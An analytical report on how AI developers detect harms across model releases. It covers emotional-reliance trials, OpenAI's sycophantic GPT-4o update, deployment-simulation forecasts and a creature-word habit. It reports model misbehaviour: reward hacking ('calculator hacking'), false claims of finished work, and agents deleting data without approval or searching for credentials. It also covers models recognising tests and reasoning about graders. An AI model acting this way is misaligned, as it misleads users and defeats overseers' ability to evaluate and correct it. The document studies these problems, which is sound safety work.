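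Emotional reliance probably develops in this way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warmer and more eager for a relationship, and others colder and more formal. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was four points.

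Attachment, by contrast, grew over the four weeks. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and these ratings rose by about two points a week on average, and faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. An A/B test lasting a few days would therefore have favoured the warm model for its initial appeal and missed most of the growth in attachment. Four weeks of use had no detectable benefit for participants' psychological or social health.

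Some effects take longer than a month to appear. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for work and other practical tasks. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group, by 0.10 standard deviations. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered again. By then, the two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group, but these differences had not been significant when the break ended.

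The break reduced loneliness more among people who had held their accounts for longer, while the time they spent with AI each day made no difference. If long use is the cause, a trial of one new version could hardly detect it. But the researchers could not assign how long people had held their accounts, and early adopters may differ in other ways.

The longest of these studies provides the weakest evidence of cause. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who stayed closely involved with the chatbots tended to spend less time with others in person and to have lower well-being. Involvement at the start did not directly predict later well-being. The chatbots may have made people lonelier, but loneliness may also have led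 people to the chatbots, and the 63% who did not answer again may have fared differently.

OpenAI released seven numbered versions in the 12 months from August 2025, so a ChatGPT user could have used several in that time. If that user became dependent on ChatGPT, each version might have contributed a little, which would make the cause hard to identify. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, looking for signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgements and decisions. These signs became more common, especially from about June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and the kinds of people giving ratings may also have changed,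 so the researchers could not attribute it to a particular model.

To study a harm that takes 100 days to develop, the company could keep a holdback group of users on the old version for at least that long, but it might replace the new version twice in that time. The comparison would then measure the effect of all the updates together, which is useful but does not show which one caused the harm. The company would also be withholding any improvements from the holdback group.

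### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's most thoroughly documented release failure was common and appeared quickly. An update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also encouraged anger, impulsive actions and negative emotions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. One change added a reward to reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that this seemed to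 be a new use of the ratings, since the company had been collecting them for a couple of years.

The new version did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before release. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked for direct harms by malicious users.

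For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) and their New York Times colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers had made many candidate versions, and the company ran A/B tests on the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

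The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it felt off. Accounts differ on how clearly they identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a specific warning before the launch, which makes its decision harder to defend. Either way, OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users.

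OpenAI began rolling out the update to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery while engineers prepared a rollback. They started the rollback on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours to complete it, to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

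The rollback removed the worst of the behaviour by returning users to a version from late March that staff called GG, which OpenAI described as more balanced. But Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to the Times these included GG. OpenAI kept GG to preserve that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Why more ratings would not have helped

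The A/B test measured users' approval, which was the wrong thing to measure. It had a small number of users, but a larger test would only have measured approval more precisely.

Suppose the difference between two versions' ratings is Δ*Q* + *b* × Δ*S*, where Δ*Q* is the change in the answers' actual quality, Δ*S* is the change in sycophancy, and *b* is how much users reward sycophancy. If the answers get worse by one point but sycophancy adds three, the new version is rated two points higher. Testing with a thousand times as many users would reduce the random error around those two points, but would not reveal that the answers had got worse. OpenAI had also trained the model on the same kind of rating that it used in the A/B test. Success in the test was therefore partly a sign that the training had worked, and only weak evidence that these ratings were the right thing to train for.

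Later research supports the assumption that *b* is usually positive when people ask for personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who used the sycophantic model came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. They also rated its answers about 9% higher for quality, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Each participant had only one conversation, and the study measured their intentions rather than their later actions.

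Ratings can reflect a harm that the user has noticed. In the Claude data, Sharma and colleagues found that the share of thumbs-up was far below average when people had acted on the model's advice, such as by sending a message it had written, and often regretted it. The share was above average when people had apparently adopted a false belief that Claude had encouraged. These people could hardly complain about an error they did not recognise, whereas the user who asked about the soggy cereal cafe already knew the idea was bad.

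There is good evidence against the stronger claim that people simply prefer flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three large collections of human judgements between pairs of answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

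But the results depended on who was judging and how. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the preference for agreeable answers was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models, and −2.3 points in a collection designed to study diverse values. OpenAI's ratings also came from ordinary users judging answers to their own questions, so they are closer to Chatbot Arena's. So *b* varies, and a developer cannot safely assume it is zero.

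The same researchers found another reason why a test can miss sycophancy. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it generally does. The Meta study used invented users and single replies, but it suggests that a model can be less sycophantic on an isolated test prompt than with someone it has a record of.

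The rate at which people return to a chatbot is no better as a check, because it rises both when the product is useful and when people come to depend on it. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Their troubles may have led them to use it heavily, but either way, a company that measured satisfaction by daily visits would rank them as its most satisfied customers.

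A direct test of sycophancy could have been small because the fault was common. Suppose staff write prompts in which the user is clearly wrong, and the share of answers that side with the user rises from 40% to 50%. For common events, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the same calculation gives 384 prompts per version. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

Serious distress among users was not especially hard to find either. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, by the rule of three, a random sample of about 4,300 users has a 95% chance of including at least one such person. In the spring, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

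### Did the reforms hold?

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with models whose appeal fades, but Kirk's trial suggests it would not be enough, because people can become more attached to a model even as they enjoy it less.

Three days after finishing the rollback, OpenAI added more specific promises. It would test for sycophancy before launches and treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Volunteers might well have caught HH's sycophancy, even though they are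 not typical users, because the users who objected to HH were ChatGPT's most vocal.

Fortune (2025) reported at the time that experts saw no easy fix for sycophancy, which they considered an industry-wide problem. OpenAI did make progress with GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

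OpenAI was still under pressure to keep people coming back. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo included a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. HH had won its A/B test partly on a similar measure.

OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. The company paused access to its long-running model when it took unauthorised actions. That fits the promise to treat behaviour as a reason to stop, although only staff were using the model. OpenAI's release notes now list many small updates, but the company took weeks to disclose the first cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time. It also released GPT-5.3 Instant before dealing with the model's teasing phrases. These phrases give people a reason to keep chatting, so an A/B test that rewards frequent use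 would probably favour them.

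## Can the use of one version predict how the next will behave?

Before releasing a new model, a developer can run it on conversations that users had with the previous version and examine its replies. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at the company tested the method on the GPT-5 series. It correctly predicted the direction of most large changes in behaviour, but its estimates for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change.

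### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose people are using version Y and the company is considering a candidate, X. The simulation then has five steps:

1. Staff draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which gives them a "prefix", and discard the rest.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
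3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Staff add any new kinds to their list and freeze a grader for each one. A grader is a set of instructions that another model uses to recognise the fault. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. If the company releases X, staff run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the results with the forecasts.

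For a fault *c*, the researchers write the forecast as *r*_c(X→Y), the rate at which X shows the fault when it continues Y's conversations. They write the rate in X's real use as *r*_c(X). They usually express the error as the larger rate divided by the smaller, so if the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of two.

Freezing the graders stops staff from changing what counts as a fault once they know the outcome, but it does not make the graders accurate. A grader that misses half of all faults will probably do so both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the predicted rate.

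### The GPT-5 study

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 200,000 came from each of the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from the Thinking version of GPT-5.4. The researchers used each version's conversations to test the next version, which gave them three sets of forecasts.

They tracked 20 categories of behaviour, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as a model claiming to have finished work it had not done. One category covered replies that reinforce delusions, but none covered general sycophancy, the fault that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update in April 2025. A replay could probably have shown that fault, since it was common and visible in single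 replies, but only if the audit had detected it or somebody had written a grader for it.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts and scoring rules on 6 March 2026. They say this was before the release, but OpenAI's changelog dates the release to 5 March. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 had been in use for more than six weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods.

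### Did it get the direction right?

OpenAI already tested for disallowed content with difficult prompts from past conversations in which models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared this test with the simulation for nine kinds of content over the three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Over all 20 categories, the simulation was right about the direction of 84% of changes that large.

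The difficult prompts did badly partly because those on extremist content were too easy. No model failed any of them, so they could not show a change, and this category accounted for three of the set's six misses. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts. The simulation was right in all four and the difficult prompts in two. With smaller changes included, each method was right in seven of nine cases for GPT-5.4.

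A developer does not know before release which rates will change a lot, so it is more useful to check how often the simulation was right when it forecast a large change. It forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the same 27 cases. The rate moved in the forecast direction in ten of those 12, and by at least that much in seven. The forecasts are accurate enough to help staff decide where to look, but some would be false alarms.

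The forecasts also correlated strongly with the real rates, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and release. But any method that ranks the behaviours roughly correctly will have a high correlation, because some are a hundred times as common as others in every version. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

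### Did it beat a forecast of no change?

The team found no support for its main hypothesis, that the simulation would be more accurate than reusing the previous version's rates. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
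| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, which staff could not have learned from GPT-5.2's record. But it also forecast that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose instead.

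The planned test scored each method by the probability its forecasts gave to the observed number of faults, then averaged the scores over the 20 categories. The simulation did better in 11 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The *p*-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. This scoring rule gives more weight to common behaviours. The simulation's loss on fabricated facts roughly cancelled its gain on tool results, and a further loss on calculator hacking made its average the worse of the two.

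Earlier versions of the analysis did not change this conclusion. The March forecasts gave a *p*-value of 0.64. The April forecasts gave 0.20, but somebody had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the rival method look worse than it was.

Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes a forecast of no change hard to improve on. The simulation was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times, and in three of the nine where it changed less. Grouping the categories this way favours the simulation in the first group, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least 1.5 times there. It is still reasonable to care more about large changes, but a company that replaced the old rates with simulated ones in every category would have made many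 of its estimates worse.

The simulation was more accurate than the difficult prompts for six of nine kinds of content (*p* = 0.047). To compare them, the team converted the prompts' results into estimated rates, using the relationship between results and rates in earlier versions. Before the team corrected an error in this conversion, the simulation had been more accurate for eight of the nine. Because the researchers made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

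### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a fault in which the model sometimes used its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. A wrong sum is easy to check, but users may trust an answer too much if they believe the model looked it up.

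The researchers later replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1 and ran their automated audit on the replies. They concluded that the audit would have found calculator hacking before release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that they knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the study. GPT-5 had not shown this fault, but its users' questions brought it out in GPT-5.1, so a replay can reveal faults that users have not yet encountered.

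Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was an easy case for the audit, however. It had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit. One success with a common fault is weak evidence of how often the audit would find a rare or subtle one.

The audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The team inferred that any new kind appears in at most about 0.003% of the model's replies. This inference depends on the audit catching every fault that appears at least ten times in the sample, and calculator hacking is the main evidence that it does.

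The same fault then produced the simulation's worst numerical error. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2, but the real rate was 35.2. In a hypothetical service with 10 million replies a day, staff would have expected 170 cases a day and seen 3,520. They would have thought the fault had almost disappeared when it had become about three times as common. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

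### Would shorter release intervals help?

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people's conversations with the old version differ from those they will have with the new one. To separate these errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the replay were perfect, this would reproduce the rates in real use, apart from chance. The total error is the product of two ratios:

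*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)]

The first bracket measures the effect of the replay environment, and the second measures the effect of using older conversations. Suppose a fault's real rate is 10, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 5, and replaying GPT-5.2's gives 8. The environment halves the rate, and the older conversations multiply it by 1.6. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 8 makes the method look more accurate than it is.

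For GPT-5.4, the replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with a factor of 21 for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they have since changed it. Tools are harder to reproduce because web pages and other outside resources keep changing.

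Shorter release intervals should reduce only the error from older conversations. If two versions are only weeks apart, people's questions have had less time to change, and the earlier replies in each conversation are more likely to resemble what the new model would have written. A faster schedule would not correct software that generates replies differently, so it would have left the worst GPT-5.4 errors mostly unchanged.

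A company can also use fresher conversations without releasing more often. The newest GPT-5.2 conversations in the study were 33 days old when GPT-5.4 came out, because the team chose a long sampling window for breadth. They later thought more recent conversations might have been better, since fault rates can vary considerably while one version is in use.

Frequent releases also leave less time to learn whether the last forecast was accurate. The team first looked at GPT-5.4's outcomes on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.5 two days later.

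A new version may differ greatly from the previous one even if it is released soon after. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. If a new version adds a tool for managing bank accounts, for instance, even recent conversations with the old version will contain few such requests.

### What a replay leaves out

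The simulation generates only one reply in each conversation, so it cannot show how the user would respond or what the model would say ten messages later. In the team's preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

This limit seems most serious for harms that develop over a conversation. The forecast for emotional reliance was 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 32.1. The use of single replies may explain part of this threefold error, but it cannot explain all of it. The comparison of old and new prefixes included conversations that GPT-5.4 had helped to shape, and it accounted for errors of at most about 2.5 times. The rest must have come from the replay environment.

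The study also covered only part of OpenAI's traffic. It left out ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API customers, Codex, employees, conversations with file attachments, and Temporary Chats, which people can use when they don't want to keep a record. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who refuse may have more sensitive conversations, in which case the study would underestimate some faults.

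Replaying old conversations can also miss very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Developers could replay more of the riskiest conversations and then adjust the estimate to account for the oversampling, but this works only if they can tell which conversations are risky. It would not help detect dangers that depend on a new ability if old conversations never call for it.

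Finally, graders often detect deception by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If future models reason less openly, graders may miss deception both in the replay and in real use. The forecast and the outcome would still agree, so comparing them after release would not reveal the missed deception.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, for example to edit files, run programs or contact other services. If a developer replays that work with live tools, the unreleased model could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. They took about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees and replayed the final turn of each with GPT-5.5.

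To make the imitation realistic, they gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared the real ending of each session with the replayed one and labelled one of them as real. When the second model had none of these aids, the judge chose the replay 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the judge chose the replay 49.5% of the time, about the 50% expected from guessing.

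OpenAI has since used this method in its system cards, the safety reports that it publishes with new models. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would, more often than GPT-5.5, take actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. When staff used the model, OpenAI's monitoring found increases similar in size to those forecast.

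This is encouraging evidence that replays can work for agents, but OpenAI gave no rates from the monitoring. Some of the replayed sessions also came from staff use of a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast relied partly on the new model's own early use. That makes it weaker evidence that use of one released version can predict how the next will behave.

GPT-6 Astra was forecast to behave better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings to these tasks for seriously unwanted actions, compared with 73 for Sol, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common. OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about its own staff's use of the model, because customers use it differently.

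### Does the model recognise the replay as a test?

If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, the test will make the model look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues expected real conversations to contain fewer clues that the model was being tested than invented prompts do. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or a test, and it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. These tests often contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

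The researchers also looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how somebody might be grading or overseeing the model. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 62% in tests designed to tempt the model into scheming and 76% in tests of reward hacking. Replay therefore seems to remove most of the problem for ordinary chat.

The evidence for coding agents is less reassuring. In the GPT-6 Astra replay, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Imperfect tools may have revealed that the session was a replay. The original sessions also came from several models, so they are not a direct comparison, and Astra may be quicker to suspect a test.

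After OpenAI removed the cases in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the improvement, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. OpenAI considers it more informative that a judge model mistook the Astra replay for the real session 42.6% of the time. However, that figure measures how realistic the replay looked to the judge, not whether Astra noticed something and behaved differently because of it.

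### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, only modestly better than chance.

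In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll report that GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in WildChat replays at a rate similar to that in real use. An outsider could therefore have found the fault using conversations at least 18 months old. But prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents as for the others. Most WildChat conversations are short, and two-thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages.

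Outsiders also cannot usually read a model's full chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for replies that concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Public conversations are therefore useful for checking common chat faults but unreliable for predicting what a new agent will do.

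### How have the published forecasts turned out?

OpenAI first published such forecasts at launch in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to bring "very significant increases" in disallowed or misaligned behaviour. In real-world use, five of the 20 rates in the later study more than doubled, though all five stayed at about 0.2% of replies or less.

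The card's forecast for harassment was equivalent to 46.6 cases per 100,000 replies, and the revised forecast in April was 36.5. The actual rate was 63.4. The replay intended to be more realistic therefore gave a worse estimate for harassment, though other changes in measurement may have contributed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method "still experimental" and acknowledges that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI forecast an increase in fabricated facts but suspected this was a false alarm, because removing personal details from the conversations might have affected the grading of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently.

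Nobody has published a fair test of those GPT-5.5 forecasts. By July, OpenAI had changed its replay so much that it considered a comparison with real use infeasible. It forecast harassment at about 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it expected the two models to produce about the same amount of disallowed content overall. The gap suggests how much the replay had changed. Improving the method between releases is sensible, but staff cannot check the old method's forecasts unless they also keep it running.

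For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared simulations of two models, rather than a simulation with real use. Errors in the simulation cancel out if they affect both models equally. The company forecast 40% more disallowed sexual content, about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. It counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many categories. If nothing had changed, about two out of 20 categories would still pass that test.

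OpenAI found no calculator hacking in the GPT-5.6 Sol replay. This result is less reassuring because the forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21, although the replay had improved since then. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. That test checks only the replay environment, not how people would use the next model.

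OpenAI promised to prioritize validating its forecasts in future cards. But the safety and alignment sections of the GPT-6 Astra card, published two months later, do not compare the GPT-5.6 forecasts with actual results or include a new forecast for ordinary ChatGPT use. Any later comparison would also have to account for OpenAI's August update to GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chat, which left only four weeks of ChatGPT use to compare with the July forecast.

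OpenAI appears to be the only developer that has published forecasts of this kind and checked them against later use. For ordinary chat, GPT-5.4 is still the only version with a published comparison between blind numerical forecasts and what happened.

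## Do lessons from one version reach the next in time?

A developer can find the cause of a fault and still repeat it in the next version, which is often in training before anyone understands the fault. In 2025 Anthropic said it had begun developing the models it was then releasing 18 to 24 months earlier, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*. Anthropic releases models much more often than every 18 months, so it must have several in development at once. A lesson from use can help only the models still at an early enough stage, which may not include the next one released.

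### The goblins

The best-documented example is a mostly harmless habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time, and OpenAI has not published the underlying rates. No test score had dropped and no training measurement had jumped, either of which might have pointed staff to a particular change.

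After the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, users and staff noticed a bigger increase in mentions of creatures such as goblins. This time OpenAI checked where the mentions came from. ChatGPT let people choose a personality for the model, and the system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which made these mentions about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in other responses.

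Staff then used Codex to compare the model's answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without creature words. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to score those with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of all mentions of goblins appeared in responses without it. During training, mentions without the prompt had risen by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI concluded that the model had learned to mention goblins from the Nerdy training and had carried the habit into its other responses.

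OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex.

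As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, and people found it in Codex's published code before OpenAI had explained it. OpenAI later published a command for removing it.

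The instruction did not change the model's weights, so it had no effect in products that used a different prompt. Gizmodo also described what appeared to be a Google employee's logs of GPT-5.5 agents running in OpenClaw, a separate program for AI agents. At least one agent had used the word "goblin" several times in one day.

OpenAI has strong evidence of where the habit was concentrated, but somewhat weaker evidence of what caused it. A reward unrelated to creatures would favour them in about half of the datasets, so 76.2% is a clear tendency, with exceptions. The reward may also have favoured playful answers in general, which happened to contain more goblins. OpenAI could have tested this by repeating the training without the reward, but it reports no such experiment.

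### A simple timing model

Suppose a company releases a version with a fault and needs *F* days to find and diagnose it. It releases a new version every *T* days, and training for each one begins *L* days before release. Suppose also that a repair can help only a version whose training has not yet begun. The *m*th version after the faulty one comes out on day *m* × *T*, so its training begins on day *m* × *T* − *L*. It can benefit if that day is no earlier than day *F*. The first version to benefit is therefore:

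*m* = ceil((*F* + *L*)/*T*)

where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. The table uses invented figures, with *F* at 120 days and *L* at 45.

| Days between releases | First version to benefit | Day on which it comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6th | 180 |
| 45 | 4th | 180 |
| 100 | 2nd | 200 |
| 160 | 2nd | 320 |
| 180 | 1st | 180 |

When versions are released every 45 days, the fault is in four of them, the original and three successors, whereas with releases every 180 days it is only in the original. The repair reaches users on day 180 in both cases. Faster releases put the fault in more versions without necessarily delaying the repair. They can also bring the repair forward, because a repair that misses one version doesn't have to wait as long for the next. With releases every 160 days, training for the first successor begins on day 115, five days before the diagnosis, so the repair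 has to wait for the second successor on day 320.

The goblin case fits this model fairly well. OpenAI has not said exactly when it found the cause, but if it did so around the time it retired the Nerdy personality, *F* was roughly 120 days from the launch of GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun, came out about 40 days later. The next numbered version, GPT-5.6, came out on 9 July 2026, about eight months after GPT-5.1. By then, counting GPT-5.1, OpenAI had released five numbered versions since the habit became noticeable.

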